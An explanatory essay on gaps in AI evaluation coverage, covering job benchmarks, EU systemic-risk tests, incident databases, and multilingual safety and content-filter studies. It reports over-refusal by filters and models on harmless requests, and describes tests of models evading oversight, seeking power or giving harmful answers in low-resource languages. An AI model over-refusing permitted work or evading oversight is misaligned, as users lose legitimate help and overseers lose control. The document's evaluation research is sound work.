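Automatic checking affects what models learn as well as what benchmarks measure. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful answers, which is easiest when a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that this kind of training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction. If so, models may also have had less useful training in subjects with few benchmarks.

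*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its main evidence is an experiment in which AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. METR got a similar result when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

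This is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would require repeated tests of both kinds of task, and Kapoor and colleagues are only now planning to repeat theirs regularly. Patel and colleagues do have results over time, with successive OpenAI models improving by about 23 percentage points in two years on business questions, more than half of which the researchers class as subjective.

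The business questions may be easier to learn than open-ended research because each one has a model solution. Patel and colleagues turned these solutions into checklists and used an AI model to mark each answer against them. Three people also graded a sample without seeing the automatic scores. A checklist is better for checking that an answer mentions the right considerations than for identifying a good idea that the instructor never had. So how open-ended a task is depends partly on whether someone has already written down what a good answer contains.

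### What should count for more?

Wang and colleagues weight each kind of work by the number of people who do it and, separately, by their total pay. The choice of weight can change which gaps look largest. Suppose a town has ten care workers earning $30,000 each and two managers earning $150,000 each. Care work accounts for 83 percent of the jobs but half of the pay. A benchmark with half its tasks in care and half in management would match the town's distribution of pay but underrepresent care work relative to employment.

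Neither measure suits every purpose. An investor may care most about pay, while a government planning for unemployment may care more about the number of jobs. Someone worried about biological weapons would want thorough testing of a few kinds of laboratory work that employ very few people. Employment and pay would also give history almost no weight, although millions of pupils study it and may ask a chatbot about it.

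Even benchmarks that matched O\*NET perfectly would miss some kinds of work, because O\*NET has its own coverage bias. It describes paid work in the United States, so it would be a poor guide to a country where many people farm for their own food or sell goods in the street. It also leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for a parent. Sun and colleagues had to add fields because the 2018 job classification behind their list lacked some newer kinds of computer work.

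### Mistakes about untested work

A model that scores high in tested subjects can do much worse in others, even on similar work. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, solved 82 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands into a computer. It fully solved only 23 percent of a set of longer professional tasks designed for the same kind of agent.

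Scores also varied widely between fields. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 averaged between about 55 and 85 percent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but less than 25 percent in education. These averages include credit for partly finished work. They come from about 150 public tasks across 13 broad domains, roughly a dozen in each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Newer models have since replaced both, and current scores are probably higher.

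A model can be good at work that few people have tested. Management accounted for only 1.4 percent of the examples in Wang and colleagues' study, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4 percent on Patel and colleagues' business questions and GPT-5.4 scored 87.2 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that agents could handle more complex tasks in design than in software engineering, the field with the most tests, though this comparison is rough because different agents had attempted different benchmarks.

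Even a direct test can leave room for both mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied every item on the checklist for only 49.6 percent of the business questions. That may sound inconsistent with 88.4 percent, but small omissions add up. If a checklist had six items and the model had an independent 88.4 percent chance of satisfying each one, it would satisfy all six about 48 percent of the time:

0.884⁶ = 0.48

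The higher figure is a reasonable guide for a manager who wants a first draft, but the lower one matters more if the manager plans to send the answer to a client without reading it.

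## Which harms do safety evaluations cover, and does the answer depend on which tests are counted?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is close to an O\*NET for the dangers of AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code as voluntary guidance on how the makers of such models can comply with the AI Act. The code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also lists 13 capabilities, such as long-term planning, and 9 propensities, or tendencies, such as inventing facts.

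In August 2025, *Bench-2-CoP* compared six benchmarks with this list. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all 194,955 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tested. To check these labels, experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled 597 of the questions themselves. Agreement between the model and the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, higher than for the two other models tested.

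In the average benchmark, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions tested hallucination (presenting false information as fact) and 31.2 percent tested reliability. These shares overlap because one question could have several labels. Only 31 questions in the whole collection concerned hacking, 17 weapons of mass destruction and 5 acting autonomously. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement, automated AI research, or colluding or coming into conflict with other AI systems.

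The expert check is little help in deciding how far to trust the zeros, because a sample of 597 questions can't show how well the judge would recognise a subject that hardly ever comes up. The judge also seems to have made some large mistakes. It labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. About 1,000 of that benchmark's questions are mathematics problems, so hundreds of them must have received the label. The expert check included only 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so mistakes on that benchmark would barely affect the overall kappa.

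### What the six benchmarks contain

The zeros are easy to believe for a different reason, which is that nobody designed these six benchmarks to test such things.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 115,700 | 59% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 30% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning | 6,511 | 3% |
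| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 2,500 | 1% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 | 0.4% |

About 70 percent of the questions come from tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so it isn't surprising that they include nothing about self-replication. The figure for MMLU also appears to include about 100,000 practice questions that come with the download, since the test itself has about 14,000. If so, half of the collection consists of questions that developers don't normally use to test models.

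The researchers then grouped the labels under the code's four systemic risks. They put 88.2 percent of the questions under harmful manipulation, but only 642 questions tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the rest were included because the judge treated a wrong answer to a factual question (about the date of a treaty, say) as a hallucination, and the researchers treated hallucination as a component of manipulation.

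Only 0.4 percent of the questions were grouped under loss of control, and that figure overstates the coverage. Of the 844 questions in the group, 813 were labeled "misalignment". Most of those came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer them all correctly and still behave badly.

The researchers selected five of the benchmarks from their list of 23 that appeared in major developers' public documents. They added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the documents mentioned. They left out programming and mathematics tests because they saw little direct connection with safety. This reason is debatable for programming, because a model needs that skill for both hacking and AI research.

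The omission of SecureBio is harder to justify. This nonprofit's tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the list of 23 shows that OpenAI and Anthropic both used them. The study included BBQ, TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA, which also had two users each. SecureBio's questions may have been unavailable, since testers usually keep such material private. But leaving them out made it almost certain that the study would find very little testing for biological weapons.

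The researchers acknowledge that their selection isn't exhaustive. They know that companies also commission confidential tests from evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, but they wanted to compare the EU's requirements with the evidence developers commonly make public. That aim is reasonable, and the study shows that high scores on MMLU and BBQ can't demonstrate compliance. But it doesn't support the paper's broader claims about "the evaluation ecosystem", which includes many tests designed for the dangers that these six benchmarks omit.

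### Nineteen benchmarks chosen to fit the risks

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026). They started with the code's four risks and looked for public benchmarks that fitted them. They ran 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks on 18 models and published the results as grades on a website. Some tests appear there but don't affect the grades.

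| Risk | Questions in the six benchmarks of 2025 | Tests in the 2026 project |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 17 on weapons | Two graded tests of willingness to help, and one ungraded test of knowledge |
| Cyberattacks | 31 on hacking | Three graded tests of help with attacks, and two ungraded tests |
| Loss of control | 15 on power-seeking and similar behaviour; none on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research | One questionnaire |
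| Harmful manipulation | 642 on the ability to manipulate | Eleven tests, several of them about political values |

The loss-of-control grade depends entirely on the questionnaire, called Advanced AI Risk. In it, a model chooses between answers about whether it wants power, resources or survival, and whether it would side with other AI systems against the people running it. The answers are weak evidence of how the model would act, and they don't show whether it could evade oversight if it tried. Anthropic's B+ for loss of control means only that its models did fairly well on this questionnaire.

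Users may not realise this. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the website and then rate their own understanding. Twenty were confident they knew what the scores represented, but only 10 were confident they knew what the scores did not represent.

The tests for weapons and hacking mostly measure whether a model will help, not whether its help would be useful. In AgentHarm, for example, a model receives requests to commit fraud or cybercrime but has no tools, so it can agree to them but can't carry them out. The manipulation tests include statements from a mid-twentieth-century scale of authoritarian personality and a task in which the model rates political leaders. None of the eleven measures whether a model can change people's minds.

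### How much of the absence came from the choice of benchmarks?

Nearly all the test material on weapons and hacking that Emmerson and colleagues used already existed when *Bench-2-CoP* appeared. Two of their tests, HarmBench and AgentHarm, date from 2024. Material on power-seeking and collusion was also available, because Anthropic released the Advanced AI Risk questions in 2022.

Tests of how AI systems behave together are also more common than the zeros suggest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found nine that mainly concern safety among several agents, though some may be newer than August 2025. All nine run in closed test environments and give the agents only limited tools, so they vary less than their number implies.

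The 2026 project has no tests of evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, so it does not fill those gaps. But Emmerson and colleagues used only a selected part of a larger list of benchmarks, so this doesn't show that such tests are missing elsewhere. METR released RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in 2024. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute described RepliBench, which tests skills a model would need to copy itself. The zeros for AI research and self-replication in the six benchmarks therefore don't hold for the field as a whole.

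A missing topic is stronger evidence of neglect when it is missing from the tests most likely to cover it. The review of 40 agent benchmarks found that none tests what happens to safety instructions when an agent summarises its earlier work. Agents do this on long tasks to save space, and the summary could omit a rule such as "never delete customer records". All 40 benchmarks are about agent safety, so this gap is much better evidence of neglect than the lack of hacking questions in MMLU.

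### Tests outside public benchmarks

A count of public benchmarks also misses most of the testing that developers, governments and independent evaluators do. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model included tests by Apollo Research of whether the model would act against the people supervising it. Eight months later, *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions about evading oversight in the benchmarks it counted. By mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reporting tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or do AI research.

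Government institutes test for many of the same dangers, sometimes before a model's release. The UK's AI Security Institute also provides Inspect, the free testing software on which Emmerson and colleagues built their project. A search for standard benchmarks could also easily miss METR's November 2026 report on abilities that could speed up AI research.

Outsiders can check much less of the evidence from private tests. Anyone can read the questions in BBQ, but a system card usually just describes a private test and summarises the results. If it reports no worrying behaviour, readers may not know whether the testers tried 20 situations or 1,000. The developer also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since published questions could help attackers or end up in a model's training data. Even so, readers often know only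 that somebody tested for a danger and can't judge how well they did it.

Developers' reports also have large gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports from developers for seven categories of social impact. Half of the reports had nothing on the best-covered category, and 92 percent had nothing on the worst-covered one. Someone who read only these reports could conclude that hardly anyone studies AI's social effects, just as someone who looked only at MMLU could conclude that nobody tests for hacking.

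### How a harm gets into a taxonomy

The EU's code concentrates on a few very serious dangers. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a much longer list and the nearest equivalent to Ulrich's directory. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), the Repository's fourth version contains many hundreds of risks from 74 frameworks by governments, companies and academics. The Repository doesn't show how to measure any of them. Emmerson and colleagues used it to link their benchmarks to the four systemic risks, but they reported scores for models, not the share of the Repository's risks that have a test.

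Most taxonomies begin with harms that somebody has already written down. The AIR taxonomy, for example, comes from 8 government policies and 16 company policies, and is the basis for a benchmark called AIR-Bench. If none of those 24 policies mentions a harm, the taxonomy has no category for it, so the benchmark has no questions about it.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, 2025) looked for such omissions by comparing the AIR taxonomy with the news. They collected English-language articles from 27 countries and had GPT-4o summarise the negative effects of AI that each article described. Two of the researchers then sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand and agreed almost every time. They needed 16 categories that the taxonomy lacked, including environmental damage, over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health and threats to humanity's existence.

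Some of these harms could become benchmark categories. For instance, a tester could check whether a chatbot encourages a lonely user to depend on it. But questioning a model cannot measure the electricity used to train it, so a safety benchmark can reasonably leave that out. A suite presented as covering the harms of AI would need to report electricity use in some other way.

Safety tests that draw on company policies also cover harms that matter to companies. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes a commercial testing tool and a test built with it. The test's ten categories come from research papers, AI companies' usage policies and the AI Act, and include copyright infringement and unqualified professional advice, either of which could get a company sued. The choice of categories had a large effect on the results. The 20 models averaged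 95.7 percent safe answers on misinformation but only 24.3 percent on privacy and impersonation, so leaving out the latter would have raised their overall average.

Earlier benchmarks are another source of coverage bias. BBQ supplied 96.4 percent of the bias questions in the *Bench-2-CoP* collection, and it concentrates on nine characteristics and mainly Western ideas of discrimination. A suite that uses BBQ for its bias section has the same limits and may miss forms of discrimination that matter more outside the West.

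Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 test for known risks in predetermined ways. Only two test for unanticipated risks, which isn't surprising because it is hard to write a question about an unknown danger. It is less excusable that only 72 benchmarks state which risks they leave out, since their makers could do so in a paragraph.

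### How often users ask

Even when a taxonomy includes a harm, the number of test questions about it says little about how often it comes up in use. To allow for this, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. They took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, and frequencies from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of requests for sexual content, which were far more common:

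self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 = 0.000011

sexual content: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 = 0.0090

By this estimate, a million requests of all kinds would produce about 11 unsafe answers on self-harm and 9,000 on sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, 0.0012, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Accounting for how often each kind of request occurs increases the difference from sevenfold, based on refusal rates alone, to more than 800-fold. The calculation leaves out severity, and one answer that helps someone kill themselves may do more harm than thousands of explicit stories.

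### What incident databases record

Reports of real incidents could reveal harms that policies and benchmarks have missed. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, which had 1,460 incidents in 2026, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which had 9,218. These figures come from Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

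Both collections depend mainly on news reports. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide what to include. 123 named people supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so the record depends a good deal on what those people read. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort articles from a news service. It groups coverage of an event within a four-day window, so an article that appears a week later can create a second entry for the same incident.

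The AI Incident Database is also strongly biased toward English. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the database's entries come "almost exclusively from media reports in English". Some contributors now use translation software to find incidents in other languages, but most submit stories they happen to come across.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. Someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and judge it relevant. Small disadvantages at each stage multiply. Suppose that 80 percent of harms to English speakers pass each stage, compared with 50 percent of harms to speakers of another language:

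0.8⁶ = 0.26 and 0.5⁶ = 0.016

The database would record about a quarter of the harms to English speakers but fewer than one in sixty of those to the other group. If both groups suffered equally, English speakers would appear to suffer about 17 times as much.

Besides language, newsworthiness affects which harms get recorded. A chatbot's shocking reply makes a good news story, but a credit-scoring program that turns down people from certain neighbourhoods may never attract a reporter. News coverage also differs between countries that share a language. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles about the negative effects of AI in six countries. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. The sample left out articles in Zulu,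 Hebrew and Hindi, so these figures describe only part of each country's news.

Counts can also jump because of how people report a harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 described many cases at once, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Another three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave such answers. The harm may well have grown, but the number of entries isn't a good measure of how much, because it depends heavily on whether somebody publishes a total.

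Official reports could eventually fill some of the gaps. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to tell the authorities about serious incidents, but nobody has to publish those reports. A California law doesn't require publication either, and it applies only to a few leading developers and mainly to catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control.

For now, the incident record is least complete in many of the places where models are tested least. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hausa, there may be no benchmark that would have revealed the problem beforehand, and English-language newspapers may not report it afterwards. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe in an untested language.

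## Do models behave less safely where the tests do not reach?

A missing test matters most if models behave worse in the situations it would have covered. Nobody can check this for a language with no tests, so the evidence comes from languages that most evaluation suites leave out but a few researchers have tested.

Early studies found that models behaved less safely in low-resource languages. In late 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach got harmful answers from GPT-4 in such languages 79 percent of the time, according to Gaikwad's *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). Mustafa and Wu report that harmful answers on MultiJail were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, and that safety scores on S-Eval were 55.85 percent in Chinese and 46.15 percent in Swahili. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) tested more than 60 models on 425,000 prompts in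 17 languages and found more toxic output in the languages with fewer resources. These models are now old, so the size of the gaps is mainly of historical interest.

### Seventy-five requests in six languages

In September 2026, Gaikwad published a much smaller test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that anyone can download. Gaikwad drew 100 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, then dropped 25 about copyright. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so a good copyright score in Yoruba would have shown only that the model lacked skill. Gaikwad used a translation program to put the other 75 requests into five languages, and Llama Guard, a small safety filter, to judge the responses.

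The table gives the number of unsafe answers, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the two kinds of request. Each interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Language | Standard requests (50) | Contextual requests (25) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 (0–7.1%) | 0 (0–13.3%) | 0% |
| Hindi | 2 (1.1–13.5%) | 5 (8.9–39.1%) | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 2 (1.1–13.5%) | 6 (11.5–43.4%) | 10.7% |
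| Bengali | 4 (3.2–18.8%) | 4 (6.4–34.7%) | 10.7% |
| Yoruba | 1 (0.4–10.5%) | 6 (11.5–43.4%) | 9.3% |
| Tagalog | 2 (1.1–13.5%) | 3 (4.2–30.0%) | 6.7% |

None of the 75 answers in English were unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages (9.3 percent). Gaikwad calculated that if the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur only about 0.13 percent of the time. But that calculation treats the 375 requests as independent, and they are the same 75 requests in five languages. A request that gets a harmful answer in Hindi may well get one in Swahili too, and the 35 unsafe answers could come from as few as 10 different requests.

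Comparing English with one language at a time avoids this problem. Eight requests got unsafe answers in Swahili but not in English, and none did the reverse. If language made no difference, each of the eight would have been as likely to fail only in English as only in Swahili, so the chance of all eight failing in Swahili would be

(1/2)⁸ = 1/256

For Tagalog, which had the fewest unsafe answers, the chance would be 1 in 32. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap.

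Errors by the judge may be a more serious problem, because no speaker of these languages checked its labels. If it wrongly flagged one in eleven harmless answers outside English and none in English, the table would look much the same even if the model were equally safe in all six languages. Gaikwad argues that the rates are a lower bound because machine translation loses some local ways of expressing harm, but that holds only if the judge did not flag too many harmless answers. Translation errors seem to matter less. When Gaikwad kept only the requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed, no language's rate changed by more than 2.4 percentage points.

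If the labels are roughly right, the test shows that a model can score perfectly in English and still give harmful answers in other languages. It can't show how often the leading models of late 2026 do so, because it covered one small, two-year-old model. Gaikwad suggests that the drop from 79 percent in 2023 to about 9 percent fits two more years of safety training, but the two studies used different models and requests.

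Gaikwad also cites a study that found up to 195 percent more failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English requests. The two groups differ in both length and language, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from language.

### Models that are less safe in English

The largest recent study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found many exceptions to the expected pattern. The researchers ran MultiJail's 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages on 61 configurations, which combined 16 models from five families with various randomness settings. GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million responses. Two of the researchers rated 300 of them and agreed with GPT-5.2's safety judgments at least 93 percent of the time.

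Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. GPT models were closer to the older pattern, often doing worst in Swahili or Javanese.

The 22 configurations represent far fewer than 22 models, because each model is counted once per setting. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on another benchmark, XSafety, and again found 22 configurations that did worst in English, this time out of 53. But this second set had eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT ones than the first. Some models seem less safe in English, but which ones depends partly on the test.

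Grok's unsafe-response rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in the low-resource languages after Zhang and colleagues corrected for failures to understand the requests. They found signs of such failures in only 2.2 percent of responses, so incomprehension is probably not the main reason Grok did better in Bengali.

Over-refusal is harder to rule out. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. Refusing such a question in Bengali counts as safe, so some of Grok's better Bengali score may come from refusing too much. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues read 300 answers from the configurations that did worst in English and confirmed that the English answers gave detailed help where those in low-resource languages refused.

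### Separating the model, the request and the language

An unsafe-response rate can't show whether a failure came from the model, the request or the translation. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

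The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols mean the following:

- θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language.
- β is the difficulty of the request in English.
- γ is the added difficulty of the language for all requests.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language.
- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

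Suppose that α is 1, θ is 3 and β is 0. In English δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the probability of a safe answer is σ(3), or 95 percent. If δ is −0.2, γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.5 in Swahili, the probability is σ(2.8 − 0.8) = σ(2), or 88 percent, and the chance of an unsafe answer is 12 percent, compared with 5 percent in English. Half of the drop from 3 to 2 comes from τ, so a developer should check that request and its translation before concluding that the model is weak in Swahili generally.

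After allowing for each language's general difficulty, Zhang and colleagues found that 44 percent of requests were harder in Javanese than in English, 34 percent were harder in Swahili, and between 17 and 27 percent were harder in each of the other seven languages. The largest values of τ were more common for physical harms such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination, possibly because models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages.

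Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, but it mattered a lot for a few requests. Six of the most extreme cases were severe mistranslations, one of which turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming it up. Native speakers also looked at 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution, in 12 but not in the other 18.

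Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a request on one try and answering it on another. Testing each request only once can therefore miss harmful answers. If a model answers a request harmfully one time in ten, a single try will miss this 90 percent of the time, but ten tries will reveal it about 65 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula to nine of the ten languages and used it to predict which answers in the tenth would be safe. The predictions ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Existing tests can therefore help identify which models and requests are risky in an untested language. They are less useful for estimating how often models fail there, because a ranking can be right even if every predicted rate is too low.

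The same may be true of untested harms. On MultiJail, models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others, though the evidence for this on XSafety was borderline. So a model's record on tested harms is some guide to how it compares with other models on an untested one. But the rate of safe answers can still differ greatly between harms. The 20 models in Contreras's test gave far more safe answers on misinformation than on privacy.

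### Content filters

Many AI products also use a content filter, a separate program that screens what users write and what the model answers. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 filters on RabakBench, a set of 1,341 texts in Singlish, the everyday mixed English of Singapore. They had a language model translate the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, following examples that language professionals had prepared.

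They scored the filters by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.9% | 68.8% | 39.0% | 2.3% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5% | 0.6% | 18.5% | 0.6% |
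| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 54.8% | 53.1% | 52.8% | 46.8% |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% |

WildGuard's F1 score of 2.3 percent in Tamil means that it missed almost all the harmful Tamil texts. If every text it flagged was harmful, its recall was about 1.2 percent, or roughly 12 of the 1,027 harmful texts. Its developers evaluated it only in English, so this is not a defect in WildGuard, just as the absence of Hungarian books is not a defect in a database of English journals. Its poor performance in Tamil becomes dangerous when a company installs the filter for Tamil speakers based on its English score.

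Filters don't always do worst in low-resource languages. LlamaGuard 4 did best in Tamil, and Qwen3Guard did better in Tamil than in Singlish. A filter can evidently work well in Tamil, so other filters' weak results there come from how their developers built them, not from the language itself.

The scores also make overcautious filters look good. About 77 percent of the texts are harmful, so a filter that flagged every text would have a precision of 77 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of about 87 percent. That is higher than the average F1 of any of the 13 filters. Someone choosing a filter would also need to know how often it blocks harmless texts.

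A user sees a harmful answer only if the model gives one and the filter misses it. Suppose a model answers 10 percent of harmful requests in both English and Tamil, and its filter misses 20 percent of those answers in English but 99 percent in Tamil. Users then receive answers to 2 percent of harmful requests in English and 9.9 percent in Tamil. The product therefore answers harmful requests about five times as often in Tamil, although the model behaves the same in both languages.

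Filter failure can also distort the measurements. Gaikwad used a smaller version of LlamaGuard 3 to judge answers, and the 8B version had F1 scores of only 47 to 55 percent on RabakBench. Judging a model's answers is a different task from screening comments, but these scores are another reason for native speakers to check Gaikwad's labels.

### Bodo

Bodo, a language of northeastern India with very little digital text, seems at first to contradict the idea that fewer resources mean worse results. *Annihilate Hates (Task 4, HASOC 2023)*, by Ghosh, Senapati and Pal, describes a 2023 contest in the HASOC series on hate speech detection. Teams trained programs to sort Facebook and YouTube comments in three languages as hateful or harmless. For each language, the table gives the labellers' agreement with one another (kappa) and the best macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two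 categories.

| Language | Training comments | Kappa | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 1,679 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Bengali | 1,281 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Assamese | 4,036 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Mustafa and Wu cite a later analysis in which Bodo also scored higher than English, 0.85 to 0.81. It found that the Bodo comments had the clearest labels and were the easiest to classify on average. The contest results support this, since a program that looked only at which words appeared in a comment scored 0.8507 in Bodo, close to the winner's 0.8565. Hateful Bodo comments in this collection probably contained words that made them easy to identify.

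The result is therefore weak evidence that Bodo speakers have better protection than English speakers. *HateDay* (2024) warns that using a different dataset for each language makes scores hard to compare, which applies both to the Bodo result and to any low score from an unusually hard test. The programs tested were also specialised ones trained on Bodo comments, not chatbots. But they show that fewer than 1,700 labelled comments can be enough to train a fairly accurate filter, at least for similar comments.

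### Refusing harmless requests

A system that blocks too much can look very safe in a language its developers barely tested. Mustafa and Wu found that only 5 of their 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure over-refusal or false alarms, and 7 do not consider them at all.

One kind of filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks tend to look odd. Mustafa and Wu report that such filters blocked 87.1 percent of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9 percent of harmless questions that mixed languages. Ordinary Bengali gets a low probability because the underlying model was trained on so little of it.

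de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, measured false alarms in 28 languages. Native speakers wrote harmless endings for sentences, and ten models labelled them. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, marked up to 40 percent of them as harmful, while Llama Guard marked almost none. But Llama Guard also missed a lot of harmful text, and its labels for harmful prompts matched people's judgements less well than those of almost any other model. A low false-alarm rate is easy to achieve by flagging very little.

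These figures combine all the languages, so they don't show whether false alarms are more common in low-resource ones. The researchers ran the models in May 2024 and had them label text, so the rates also don't show how often a current chatbot would refuse a harmless question. De Wynter and colleagues compare languages only on harmful prompts, where every model agreed with people less in low-resource languages, by up to about 10 percent.

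Unfamiliar expressions can cause false alarms even in a widely tested language. Singaporeans express frustration by talking about jumping onto the train tracks, and Chua and colleagues report that most filters treat the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. People who keep setting off these false alarms may switch to standard English or stop using the product.

A model can also over-refuse more in a language where it is less vulnerable. Mustafa and Wu report that on LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages, Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was more likely to object to harmless requests. Arabic and Thai would therefore rank above English in a suite that counted only harmful answers, but below it in one that counted only refusals of harmless requests.

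### Thin safety training and weak comprehension

Models learn many languages from the general text they are first trained on, but most of their later safety training is in English. A model may therefore be able to explain something dangerous in Swahili without having learned to refuse in that language. Mustafa and Wu consider this a likely cause of the gaps. It fits the results for GPT models but can't explain why Grok did worse in English.

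Closing the gap may also not require much safety training in other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had high unsafe-response rates in low-resource languages. The researchers trained versions of the model to refuse harmful requests and tested them on the RTP-LX prompts. The version trained on a balance of languages had unsafe-response rates of 2.30 percent in high-resource languages and 2.16 percent in low-resource ones. The version trained only in English had even lower rates of 1.56 and 0.99 percent. Refusal can evidently carry over from English, at least in one small model and for toxic text. Such training could also increase over-refusal.

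Poor command of a language can make a model look safer. A model that can't write Yoruba lyrics can't infringe their copyright, and one that writes poor Yoruba may give instructions too garbled to follow. This protection should fade as models improve, so a developer who tested an early model in Yoruba and found little harm would need to repeat the test on its successors.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the most capable current models. The models Zhang and colleagues name are mostly smaller or faster versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models may understand low-resource languages better and may also have had more safety training, and these two differences would push the rate of harmful answers in opposite directions.

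## Can an English test suite be made multilingual by translation?

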